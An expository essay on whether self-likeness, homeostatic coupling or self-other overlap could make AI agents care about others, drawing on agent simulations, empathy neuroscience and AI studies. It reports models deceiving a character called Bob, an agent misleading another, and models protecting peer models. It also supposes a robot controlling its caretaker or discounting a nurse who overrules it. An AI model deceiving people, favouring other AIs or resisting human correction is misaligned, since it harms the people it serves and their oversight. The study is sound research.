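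Albarracin and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed amount of concern among everyone instead. With a λ of 0.6 and a thousand people, each person would get a weight of 0.0006, and the agent might barely respond to one of them starving. They also acknowledge that their model can show what concern for others does but not where it comes from, because they set the weight themselves.

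## How likeness to itself tells the agent whom to help and what they need

In the main coupling experiments, the agent received its partner's energy level directly from the simulation. A robot nurse would have to work out a patient's needs from outward signs, and it would also need a reason to take those needs into account. Researchers in the homeostatic program expect likeness to help with both. An agent that knows how it looks when hungry can recognise hunger in a similar creature, and it may come to treat similar creatures as part of itself if it depends on them. Simulations give some support to the claim about recognising needs, but the claim about whom to include still rests mostly on argument.

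### Learning from its own expressions

Yoshida and Man gave each agent an *encoder*, a small neural network that turns its energy level into five numbers that others can see. These numbers serve as a facial expression. The researchers set the encoder's connections at random and kept them fixed. They gave both agents the same encoder because they assumed that animals of one species show their feelings in similar ways.

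The possessor had to learn to get from an expression back to an energy level. It did this with a *self-decoder*, a second network that it trained on itself. It could sense its own energy and see its own expression, so it could check every estimate:

error = average of (estimated energy − actual energy)²

Training reduced this error. The possessor then applied the decoder to its partner's expression to estimate the partner's energy. In the coupled conditions, it calculated the partner's drive from this estimate because it never learned the true value.

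The possessor can misread its partner if the two agents have different encoders. With a simpler encoder, an agent's expression might be a single number, twice its energy level, and the possessor would learn to halve any expression it sees. When a hungry partner shows −1, the possessor correctly estimates its energy as −0.5. Now suppose the partner's expression is twice its energy plus 1. At an energy of −0.5, the partner shows 0, and the possessor estimates its energy as 0, which is the set point. If the partner eats its fill and reaches 0, it shows 1, and the possessor estimates 0.5, as if the partner had eaten too much. Based on these estimates, the possessor would do best to keep the partner permanently underfed. Yoshida and Man did not test a partner with a different encoder.

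Byrnes's account of human empathy begins similarly, with predictors that learn from a person's own feelings. But these predictors respond to learned concepts, so anything that brings stress to mind, such as a curt message, can activate them. The self-decoder can read only the kind of signal that the agent's own body produces.

The researchers ran each version 20 times. To see how much the decoder contributed, they also tested it untrained, so that its estimates came from random connections. The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived in the corridor task, with 95% confidence intervals.

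| Condition | What the possessor perceived of its partner | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive | Decoded estimate | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | Nothing | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full | Raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full | Decoded estimate | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An unfed partner in this task starves after about 333 steps, so the cognitive agents did little or nothing for their partners. In the full condition, training the decoder more than doubled survival. In the affective condition, the intervals overlap, so the benefit of training is less certain.

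Coupled agents with an untrained decoder, which had learned nothing about their own expressions, kept their partners alive three to five times as long as unfed partners survived. Yoshida and Man had not expected the untrained decoder to work. The effect didn't appear in the simpler food-sharing task, where energy was only High or Low, and they suspect that continuous energy levels made the difference.

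A random encoder and a random decoder could still give the agent a crude signal of its partner's hunger. Unless a network of this type contains constant offsets, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, and doubling the input doubles the output. The set point in the corridor task was also 0, so a partner's energy could pass through both networks and come out as a number that was 0 at the set point and moved further from 0 as the partner starved. The drive formula squares that number, which would give a signal too weak to matter in some runs and strong enough in others. This would fit the wide intervals. If this is right, part of the helping did not depend on the agent's knowledge of itself.

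### Judging pain one has never felt

If people read others through their own experience, someone who has never felt pain should be bad at recognising it in others. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested this with people who have congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare hereditary condition. In these patients, a self-decoder for pain would have had no pain to learn from. According to Neurocritic's blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the study had twelve patients, and neither long pinpricks nor heat of 50 degrees Celsius caused them any discomfort.

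The patients and a large control group rated the pain of imaginary events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, on a scale from 1 to 10. They also judged pain from people's faces. Finally, they rated video clips of accidents in which the injured person neither showed nor voiced pain, such as a gymnast falling from a bar.

The patients did about as well as the control group on the imaginary events and the faces. But they rated the accidents as less painful, disagreed more with one another about them, and found them less upsetting to watch. They could have learned which events hurt from a lifetime of hearing people talk about pain, and a face shows pain directly. They had trouble when they had to judge the pain from the accident itself, with neither what they had heard nor a face to guide them. An AI that had learned about pain only from human writing might have the same trouble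 with a patient who couldn't complain.

The patients' pain ratings for both faces and accidents were closely related to their scores on a questionnaire about emotional empathy, but the control group's were not. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer concluded that people can feel empathy for others' pain without experiencing pain normally themselves, but that they may then greatly underestimate it unless they are empathic enough to compensate.

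Danziger and other colleagues later scanned the brains of 13 such patients and 13 controls while they watched injuries and pained faces. Jarrett reported in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (2009) that the insula and mid-cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with pain, became active in both groups. More activity there went with more physical arousal in the controls but not in the patients. Patients with higher empathy scores showed more activity in areas that people use to take another person's perspective, and the researchers thought this might be how the patients compensated.

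These patients had suffered in other ways, and Danziger's team suggested that they might have drawn on grief or rejection, which also activate the insula and mid-cingulate cortex. The studies therefore show that someone can recognise a feeling they have never had, but they leave open whether an agent with no feelings of any kind could do so.

Growing up without pain may also make the brain develop unusually. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (2017) describes an attempt to avoid this problem by using hypnosis to reduce people's own pain. Their brains then responded less to other people's pain too, although hypnosis might also have made them less attentive. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) reports that people who feel pain when they see someone else in pain had a lower pain threshold themselves. Our own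 pain probably helps us recognize other people's, though some people manage without it.

Likeness to itself could guide the agent without making it replay the other's feeling. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (2016) compared brain activity during people's own pain with brain activity while they observed pain, in a main sample of 28 people. The two patterns differed, and the researchers concluded that observers represent the other person's state of mind instead of reusing their own pain circuits. They suggested that this might explain why people give too little weight to others' suffering.

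### When the same needle feels different

Reading by likeness faces a harder test when another person's feelings are also the reverse of the observer's, because the observer's own experience is then misleading. In *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety (2010) told volunteers about patients with a rare neurological disease who supposedly felt pain from the soft touch of a cotton swab but felt an injection as a harmless touch. The volunteers also heard about patients with tinnitus (ringing in the ears), who felt touches and injections in the usual way.

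The researchers scanned 23 volunteers as they looked at photographs of hands and imagined what each patient felt. In one task, the volunteers decided whether a pained or a neutral face matched the patient's feeling, and they were mostly right. They made the most mistakes when patients couldn't feel the injections, with an error rate of 8.7%, compared with 3% for injections into tinnitus patients. Decisions about the patients who couldn't feel the injections also took longer, about 2.1 seconds instead of 1.6.

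When the swab hurt a patient, the volunteers' insula and cingulate cortex responded much as they did when an injection hurt a tinnitus patient. The volunteers also reported about the same concern in both cases. A swab's touch means little to most people, so the volunteers had no strong reaction of their own to interfere with their response to the patient's pain.

The painless injections did provoke such a reaction. Volunteers felt more personal distress at these than at harmless touches of ordinary patients, although neither hurt the patient. Brain areas involved in self-control and in telling oneself apart from others also became more active. Lamm and colleagues think the volunteers were holding back their own response to the needle to consider the patient's.

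Seeing a needle did not set off this response automatically. When volunteers in a separate test only had to look for odd details in the pictures, such as a missing needle tip, the areas associated with pain did not respond.

The study shows that people can apply a rule about someone else's feelings that contradicts their own, but not that they could have discovered the rule, because the researchers had explained it to them and the photographs contained no expressions from which to learn it. The patients with the disease were also fictional. Still, the volunteers could set their own reading aside, while the simulated agent's self-decoder would give it no way to do so if its partner had a different encoder.

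### Taking a partner into the self

An agent can know how a partner feels without caring about those feelings. The October 2025 version of *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, revised February 2026) proposed, in an argument from vulnerability, that an agent could come to include others in what it protects.

Their vulnerable agent avoids *terminal states*, from which no action leads anywhere else, by keeping as much control as it can over what happens next. Researchers call this control *empowerment*. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the state that results. Channel capacity is an idea from the theory of communication. It is the greatest amount of information that the actions could carry about the outcome:

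empowerment = the largest possible value of I(actions; later state)

I stands for mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing the actions helps to predict the later state. When nothing depends on chance, the formula equals log₂ of the number of different states the agent can bring about.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive to any of 8 rooms. Its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If its motor fails, it can reach only the room it is in, and its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. All terminal states have an empowerment of 0, so an agent that tries to keep its empowerment high for a long time has a reason to avoid breaking down.

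If a caretaker unlocks a door to 8 more rooms whenever the robot asks, the robot can reach 16 rooms, so its empowerment is 4 bits. That drops to 3 bits if the caretaker falls ill and can't unlock the door.

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that the robot might come to treat the caretaker as part of itself. An agent that is part of the world it acts in may be unsure where it ends. It might count an arm as part of itself because the arm moves when the agent decides to move it and helps keep the agent functioning. A reliable partner who has a similar body and coordinates with the agent could nearly fit the same description. The researchers also expect agents with the same vulnerabilities to understand one another's needs and risks more easily.

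The early steps of this argument are sound, but they apply to anything useful. An automatic door would add the same 1 bit as the caretaker. Empowerment can also give an agent a reason to control people. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* explains that a "sensor" selects which parts of the future count, so an agent need not try to influence everything. If those parts include the caretaker's location, a robot that could shut him in any of 4 rooms would have 2 more bits of empowerment than one that could control only its own movements.

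The October version adds that care may help an agent with its own mortality, since those it has helped can outlive it. But empowerment doesn't support this step, because the robot's empowerment after its own end is 0 whatever happens to the caretaker. His later life therefore gives the robot no reason to act unless it already counts him as part of itself.

### The agent that let its pet roam

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite the agent that made room for its pet. In that experiment, from *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues replaced reward with a drive toward variety. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains that, on this theory, animals seek food so that they can go on exploring, whereas the usual view is that they explore to find food and other rewards.

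At each step, the agent gains:

α × (variety in its own actions) + β × (unpredictability of what happens next)

The researchers measured both quantities as entropy, which is highest when there are many possibilities and all are equally likely. They put the agent in a grid with a pet that moved at random. The agent used a lever in a corner to open and close a fence, which could confine the pet to one part of the grid but didn't affect the agent.

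The agent kept track of the pet's location, so the pet's wandering made the agent's future less predictable. In open space the pet had 9 equally likely moves, including staying still, which gives an entropy of ln 9, or about 2.20. Beside a straight closed fence it would lose 3 of those moves, and the entropy would fall to ln 6, or about 1.79. With β at 1, the agent would lose about 0.41 at that step. But by leaving the fence open, the agent gave up the variety it could get by working the lever.

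When β was 0, the fence was open about half the time and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it started. When β was 1, the agent left the fence open almost all the time.

This is a thin kind of altruism, because the pet had no needs and the agent valued its movements only as a source of unpredictability. A leaf blowing about behind the fence would have worked as well, and a panicking pet could have scored as high as a contented one. In another of their experiments, agents were more attracted to a room that moved them around at random as β increased, although agents that planned further ahead spent less time there. Likeness also played no part in how the agent treated the pet. The pet had the same set of movements as the agent, but the formula did not compare the two.

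The result also doesn't carry over to empowerment, which Christov-Moore and colleagues treat as a related drive. Empowerment rewards an agent for outcomes that its own actions determine. A pet or person who wanders off freely therefore counts as noise, while one who goes where the agent sends them extends its control. An AI designed around one of these drives could treat people quite differently from one designed around the other.

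### Useful partners and partners who matter

Christov-Moore and colleagues write that the welfare of others becomes "instrumentally and potentially constitutively relevant" to an agent's own viability. Suppose a robot relies on a caretaker to open a door. An automatic door could replace him if he matters to the robot only instrumentally, but if he matters constitutively, his welfare is part of what the robot is trying to preserve, even after the automatic door is installed.

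Yoshida and Man's coupled agents are closer to the constitutive case, because a partner's hunger counted in their drive whether or not the partner was useful. But the researchers built in this coupling, so the experiment shows how an agent behaves after its self has expanded. It doesn't show whether the self would expand without being designed to.

An agent might learn that its partner behaves much like one of its own limbs, but this would change its beliefs and not its reward formula. For the discovery to change what the agent wants, a designer would have to calculate its drive over whatever it currently regards as itself. Such an agent could also learn to leave someone out, such as a caretaker who grew slow and forgetful and so fit the description of a reliable partner less and less well.

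Being part of someone's self is also different from being cared about as a person. A woman looks after her hand, but she also decides what it does, and she might agree to an amputation to save her life. A robot that saw the caretaker as part of itself might keep him healthy while treating his refusals as malfunctions. It might also judge his feelings less accurately. The volunteers in the needle study judged the unusual patients correctly by keeping in mind that the patients' feelings were not their own, and an agent that did not clearly distinguish itself from its partner could find that harder.

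## Whether likeness alone is enough to produce care

The argument for taking partners into the self applies only to an agent that depends on others and plans far ahead. But Beren Millidge, who writes about neuroscience and AI, argued in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that even an agent with purely selfish rewards may come to care somewhat about similar agents, as a side effect of how it learns. Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that this side effect probably exists but would barely last beyond a moment in early childhood.

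### How empathy might come free

A brain gets innate rewards for only a few things, such as food and affectionate touch, but it has to judge many situations it has never been in. Millidge thinks it does this with a *reward model*, a learned estimate of how rewarding a situation will be, based on the concepts the situation brings to mind. A child who gets hugged learns that hugs are good. When she sees another child getting a hug, many of the same concepts become active, so her reward model rates that hug as good too. This is a mistake, since the other child's hug gives her nothing, but Millidge thinks empathy starts from mistakes like this.

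A brain could avoid them by keeping completely separate concepts for itself and for others. Millidge considers this wasteful, because the brain would need one concept for "my hug" and another for "someone else's hug", and likewise for everything else. That would take at least twice the storage and experience.

If Millidge is right, the more an agent's concept of another being overlaps with its concept of itself, the more the value it places on itself extends to that being. He points to findings that people empathise more with their own group than with outsiders, and more with species closely related to humans. An AI that learned from human writing might represent people much as it represents itself, and so care about them. But he adds that an AI spread across a data centre would have no human body and, unlike a human brain, could be copied. On this view, machines with vulnerable bodies would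 start out more like humans, and so more inclined to empathise with them.

### The value of someone else's hug

Suppose an agent has three concepts, "hug", "me" and "other", each with a weight. The value it puts on a situation is the sum of the weights of the active concepts:

value of my hug = hug + me

value of another's hug = hug + other

After each experience, the agent changes every active weight by half the difference between the reward it got and the value it expected. Its own hugs give a reward of 1, and other people's give 0.

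| Experience | Hug | Me | Other | Value of another's hug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets a hug | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sees another's hug | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Gets a hug | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| Sees another's hug | 0.3125 | 0.625 | −0.3125 | 0 |
| Many more of both | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

After its first hug, the agent values another's hug at 0.5, although it has never gained anything from one. This is the spillover that Millidge describes. A single unrewarding example removes the spillover. It returns at a quarter of its former size after the agent's next hug, and eventually disappears.

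Byrnes argues that brains learn in the same way, and gives the example of tofu and feta. Although both are foods that look similar and can be picked up with a fork, an adult's opinion of one has no direct effect on their opinion of the other, because the two taste different. A child who loves tofu might like the look of feta at first, but only until they taste it or someone explains that it isn't tofu. "I am eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed is eating tofu" are also easy to tell apart, because I get full only in the first case.

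The final weights are also consistent with the point about efficiency, because the agent still uses one concept of a hug for everyone. It has only learned a negative weight for "other" that cancels the positive weight for "hug". Byrnes accepts that this overlap in meaning lasts, but says it gives the agent no motive to help.

Greater likeness would only delay the result. Suppose the agent and the other being share nine active concepts and each have one that the other lacks. If each experience still corrects its own error exactly, the agent will at first value the other's hug at 0.9, and each round of correction will leave 81% of the spillover instead of 25%. After twenty rounds, the other's hug will be worth about 0.01, because one reliable difference is enough for the agent to learn that it gains nothing from the other's hugs.

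If the agent instead stops learning whenever it thinks about someone else, the weights stay at 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another's hug keeps its value of 0.5 however many hugs the agent sees.

### Why adults still wince

Adults respond to other people's feelings, so Byrnes has to explain why experience doesn't erase the response. His answer, both in his account of empathy and in a discussion of Millidge's essay, is that the brain can withhold the error signal while it simulates someone else.

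Millidge agreed that strong optimisation, or training that pushes hard for reward, would probably remove the spillover. He also thinks people generally lose a lot of empathy with age and repeated exposure. Other mechanisms could use what remains as a raw signal. One might check whether the signal concerns a friend or an enemy, and return a positive or negative reward accordingly. This is close to Byrnes's compassion / spite circuit. Millidge and Byrnes still disagree about where empathy comes from, but both now expect other mechanisms to shape it.

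Some spillover might survive because correcting it isn't worth the trouble. Byrnes still cringes when he sees someone punched in the stomach. He argues that if a flash of movement has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, it makes sense to tense up every time, because about 50 needless flinches do less harm than one serious injury. The brain should therefore learn only weakly from such false alarms.

Marc Carauleanu, an AI safety researcher, has tentatively suggested that something similar protects empathy when the stakes are low. Byrnes objected that someone who loves chocolate chip cookies but is indifferent to peanut butter ones won't take a cookie from a plate labelled "peanut butter" on the chance that the label is wrong. Helping also tends to require giving up more than flinching does, and an agent that gives away its food has good reason to learn that it gets nothing back.

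Millidge cites a brain-recording study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents. Their brains at first showed an empathic response to people on both sides, then suppressed the response to the other side. This supports the idea of an automatic reaction that people can inhibit. But the adolescents had had years to learn that another person's pain doesn't hurt them. If their reactions were only spillover that learning hadn't yet corrected, that experience should have weakened them. The finding fits a signal protected from such learning at least as well as it fits empathy that arises as a by-product.

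### Empathy with an off-switch

*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?*, a more speculative essay, proposes that our ancestors first evolved circuits for predicting other apes, because it mattered who would share food or join an alliance, and later reused them to predict themselves. In this account, predictions about a companion's happiness and about one's own go to the same "memory address", and the brain follows a rule like "if you predict that you'll be happy, be happy". Predicting that a companion will be happy therefore makes the onlooker happy too, unless a flag marks the prediction as being about someone else.

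Kindness by default, with exceptions, also resembles *tit-for-tat*, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The essay gives this resemblance as a reason evolution might have kept the arrangement.

This account has an advantage over simple spillover because a prediction of happiness that makes someone happy comes true, leaving no error to learn from. But if every such prediction came true, a brain could feel fed just by expecting to. Empathy would therefore again depend on a special mechanism, one that selects which predictions can fulfil themselves.

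The essay also describes working out what others think as something people have to switch on, and leaves open why sharing their feelings should be automatic if it depends on that work. In the needle experiment by Lamm and colleagues, the sight of a needle did not automatically set off a response to pain, which is another reason to doubt that sharing feelings is automatic.

### Where the protected signal has to go

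Switching learning off while an agent thinks about others would preserve the spillover, but it could also preserve mistakes. If the agent's value for another's hug stays at 0.5, it will keep hugging a cat that hates being hugged, because nothing the cat does can change the weights.

Byrnes's predictor avoids this because it responds to concepts of feelings rather than to particular events such as hugs. The agent's knowledge of the world can keep changing. Once the agent learns that the cat dislikes hugs, the thought of hugging the cat brings the concept of displeasure to mind, and the predictor responds to that concept.

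In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the predictor's output is an input to the innate circuit that produces reward, not a value itself. Suppose the predictor outputs 0.5 for a friend's pleasure during a hug. With a friend-or-enemy value of +1 and an arousal of 0.5, the simplified circuit gives a reward of 0.25. The ordinary reward model is still learning, and it now trains on a reward of 0.25 for the friend's hugs instead of 0. Its weights settle at about 0.42 for "hug", 0.58 for "me" and −0.17 for "other". These give the friend's hug a value of 0.25, which will last because the reward keeps arriving.

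For an enemy, the same pleasure would give a reward of −0.25. A reader of *Against empathy-by-default* described a similar reaction in strategy games. After a sudden comeback against a slightly stronger opponent, the reader imagines the opponent's dismay and chuckles, but feels a little sorry for an opponent who is clearly outmatched. The reader understands how both opponents feel, so that understanding can't explain the difference.

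### Training a model to treat Bob as itself

Engineers can also create overlap directly. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make a model process information about itself and others more similarly. The idea came from research on empathy, including evidence that extreme altruists' brain responses to their own distress and to other people's overlap more than usual.

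The experiment on language models used pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the model plans to steal something and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, it has to suggest a room to a burglar called Bob, who has the same plan. The model was trained to reduce the average squared difference between its internal activity at one layer on the two prompts.

They then tested the models on a story in which one room holds a cheap object and another holds an expensive one. The model wants to steal the expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. They counted it as deception if the model pointed him to the cheap object.

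| Model | Deceptive answers before | When told to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The effect carried over to some new stories. In a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models but hardly changed in Mistral. Scores on a general test of ability stayed about the same for Mistral and dropped slightly for the other two.

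These effects are large, but they concern honesty in a few short stories, and a model can answer Bob honestly without caring what happens to him. The models also kept much of what they would need to deceive him. When the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always identified where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time. The role of overlap is also uncertain, because Gemma's overlap didn't change in one main type of layer, though it increased in another.

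A second experiment bears more closely on the dispute, because the agent still earned reward for deception during overlap training. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent that didn't know followed the blue one. The blue agent got a reward when the red one ended up near the wrong landmark, so it learned to lead the red agent there before going to the goal. After the researchers added overlap training, the blue agent came to behave much like one that had never had a reason to deceive.

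The training kept pushing the agent toward overlap, so this result is only weak evidence that overlap can survive when reward works against it. A better test of Byrnes's argument would be to stop training for overlap, keep rewarding deception, and see whether the honest behaviour lasted.

The blue agent may also have become honest without becoming considerate. The red agent following it was out of sight in the "self" version of each scene and in view in the "other" version. Training the blue agent to process both versions alike would encourage it to act as if nobody were there. It had deceived the red agent by taking a detour, so ignoring the red agent would have been enough to make it go straight to the goal.

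Byrnes thinks the whole proposal fails for a simpler reason. Someone who asks an AI for a sandwich doesn't want it to make one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues recognise that an AI needs to keep useful distinctions between itself and others. In the landmark experiment, they added a penalty for moving differently from the original agent in the same situation, and they expect to use something similar in language models. But an AI that can tell whether a sandwich is for itself or someone else also has the information it needs to put itself first.

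### When someone else's happiness pays

An agent could also learn to value someone's happiness because it really predicts a reward. Psychologists at the University of Southern California, including Yi Zhang and Leor Hackel, tested this in people. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States. According to Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care*, participants watched a cartoon character go through everyday events, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number rose or fell to show the participant's gain or loss. Some participants gained when the character was happy, while for others this was reversed.

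Participants who had gained from the character's happiness later reported more empathy for the character in new scenes, even when no rewards were involved. They also worked harder to earn rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character and sometimes lost points if they chose one the character would like. Those who had learned to link the character's happiness with reward were more likely to choose the gift the character wanted, or hesitated longer before choosing another.

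The comparison between the two groups is evidence that self-interest can lead to concern for someone else. Both groups watched the same character and only the rewards differed, so it doesn't show that likeness alone is enough to produce care. It also leaves open how much of the gap came from greater empathy in one group and how much from reduced empathy in the other.

The lasting effect doesn't necessarily contradict Byrnes's claim in *Social drives 1* that people promptly unlearn desires that fail to predict reward. A few scenes without rewards may not teach someone that the character's happiness no longer brings any. The participants were also adults who already had social instincts, and on Byrnes's account their gains could have led them to see the character as a friend. The experiments can't distinguish this explanation from a learned association that takes time to fade. A machine without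 social instincts might lose interest sooner.

### What a vulnerable machine would have to keep

Reward for another's welfare could arise naturally for a vulnerable machine. Suppose a robot can't recharge itself, but a caretaker reliably recharges it when healthy. If the caretaker's health brings the robot an average reward of 0.4, the robot will learn to value it at 0.4. The robot won't unlearn that value through experience, because it is accurate. One reader of *Against empathy-by-default* proposed a similar origin for kindness in social animals, whose young depend on others and may do better when those around them do well.

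Byrnes doubts that children's concern for their parents would outlast their dependence on them. He wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but once he was old enough he started driving without a second thought. He asks why people would, out of habit, keep caring about their parents once they can support themselves. He adds that teenagers are notorious for ignoring their parents' welfare even while they still depend on it. He also sees no reason why a habit of being nice to one's parents would extend to everyone else, since children don't grow up calling everyone "mom and dad".

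The reader replied that kindness still brings good results in almost every setting, so people are right to keep expecting them. That may be true of people who live among others able to return a favour or hold a grudge, but it is less reassuring about a machine that no longer needs anyone. If the robot gets an automatic charger, the caretaker's health will stop bringing it any reward, and the value of 0.4 will fade as the value of another's hug did.

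Homeostatic coupling would keep rewarding a robot for helping its caretaker even after the caretaker stopped being useful. Without this coupling, Yoshida and Man's agents did little or nothing for a hungry partner, even when they could detect its hunger. A designer who wants the robot's concern to last would therefore have to build in the coupling and prevent the robot from removing it, or else keep the robot dependent on people, which would become harder as it grew more capable.

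## Whom an agent guided by likeness leaves out or wrongly includes

Even if designers make other beings' needs count toward a machine's own drive, likeness can mislead the machine in two ways. It may misread human needs if it learned to recognise need from its own body. It also may not put people first if it cares most about whatever resembles it or works well with it.

### A hungry person who looks content

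An agent can end up underfeeding a partner that shows hunger differently from how the agent does. Calculating the rewards shows how strong the pull toward underfeeding would be when the partner is a person. Let *s* be energy, with a set point of 0, and let *v* be an expression that others can see. The reward settings below come from Yoshida and Man, and the expressions are invented.

The machine's expression v depends on its energy s as v = 0.5s, so it learns to estimate energy as 2v. People look a little more cheerful than the machine at every energy level, with v = 0.5s + 0.3. When the machine applies its rule to a person, its estimate is always 0.6 too high.

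| Person's real energy | Expression | Machine's estimate | Real drive | Estimated drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| −0.3 | 0.15 | +0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.15 | −0.3 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The machine registers a well-fed person as having overeaten and a badly depleted one as fine. With a coupling weight of 0.5 and β at 100, it would receive a total reward of 100 × 0.5 × 0.36 = 18, before discounting, as the person's energy fell from 0 to −0.6. The machine wouldn't have to take anything from the person. If it kept the food, the person's energy would reach −0.6 in 200 steps at the corridor task's rate of energy use.

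The machine would lose 0.5 by giving the depleted person a meal worth 0.1. It would gain from giving a meal only once the person's energy fell below −0.65. The person might survive if the machine fed them only then, but agents in the field task could no longer move once their energy fell below −0.7.

More practice wouldn't help, because the machine can check its decoder only against its own energy, and there every estimate is right.

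The decoder also has no output for needs that the machine lacks. Suppose a care robot regulates only its battery and temperature, and moves slowly when its battery is low. If a nurse is moving slowly after 30 hours without sleep, the robot might conclude that she needs energy and bring her a sandwich. It might not detect any need in an old man who is warm and fed but hasn't spoken to anyone for a week. Unlike the patients who couldn't feel pain, the robot has no related experience to draw on. A phone at 3% charge would have a need more familiar to the robot than the old man's, because the robot also runs on a battery.

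### Who resembles a machine

Likeness may also affect whom a machine cares about. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect an agent's self to grow to include "similarly embodied agents" that coordinate with it, behave reliably and share its prospects of survival. They compare this to how social animals quickly identify with others who mimic them or move in time with them. They leave to future work how agents with different bodies would treat one another, which is the situation of any machine among people.

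The table applies their criteria to a care robot in a hospital. It is an inference from what they wrote, and nobody has tested it.

| | Similar body | Coordinates with the robot | Reliable | Robot depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another care robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Charging dock | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse who follows the robot's schedule | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse who often overrules the robot | No | Less | Less | Yes |
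| Visitor it has never met | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Newborn baby | No | No | No | No |

A robot that cares for others according to their likeness to itself could wrongly include its charging dock, which isn't an agent, because Christov-Moore and colleagues say that an agent's model of itself may take in any reliable and coordinated part of the environment. The robot would care least for a baby, whom most people would put first. It would also care less for a nurse who overrules it than for one who goes along with it, although the nurse who overrules it may be the one who catches its mistakes.

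Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that in the long run the robot depends on a whole civilization, which needs babies, strangers and people who argue. That is true, but a civilization can survive the loss of almost any one member, so this dependence gives the robot much less reason to look after a particular baby than to keep hospitals running.

### Do AI systems favour one another?

No experiment has yet made a homeostatic agent choose between a person and another machine. Language models provide only indirect evidence, since they have no bodies or needs.

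In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and each pair appeared in both orders. The researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written each description.

| Item | Models preferred GPT-4's text | People preferred GPT-4's text |
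|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human figures come from only 13 people, and the models are now old. When GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the gap remained large for products but disappeared for films. The models also didn't know who had written the texts, so they may have been responding to something other than AI authorship (Yu, 2025, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*).

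If likeness to itself guided a model's choices, we might expect it to prefer its own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this in 21,828 of the same trials. Models chose their own text about 2 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference small enough to be chance. The test could have missed a real effect of that size, but probably not one of 5 points. This doesn't rule out likeness altogether, because the five models may still resemble one another more than they resemble any human writer. The trials also measured only which writing the models preferred, which is very different from whether they care about the writer.

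*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports behavior closer to care. All eight models it tested acted to protect another model without being told to, especially if that model had been cooperative. This fits the idea that cooperation guides whom an agent cares for, but it doesn't show that any of the models would put a machine ahead of a person.

### Pain on the other team

Humans have the bodies and needs that language models lack, but their empathy often favours their own group. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* describes an experiment in which Chinese and Caucasian participants watched videos of a needle or a cotton swab touching people's faces. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, which also respond to one's own pain, increased when the needle pricked someone from the participant's own group. The cingulate showed no increase when the needle pricked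 someone from the other group.

The two groups in that experiment looked different, but group bias doesn't depend on appearance. In *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering*, Hein, Silani and colleagues had soccer fans watch a fan of their own team or a rival team experience pain, then let them help by taking some physical pain themselves. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* reports that the insula responded more strongly to a fellow fan's pain than to a rival's. The larger this difference, the more willing participants were to share a fellow fan's pain rather than a rival's. A rival's pain produced more activity in the ventral striatum, an area associated with pleasure, much as Byrnes's circuit would predict for an enemy.

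The rival fans had the same kind of body and felt the same kind of pain, so the difference came from loyalty, and a self-decoder would have read both groups equally well.

Even arbitrary team membership can affect how the brain responds to other people. In *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group*, the insula responded more to members of a participant's own team, whether or not they were in pain. Some of these brain responses may therefore reflect greater interest in one's own team rather than greater empathy with its members' pain.

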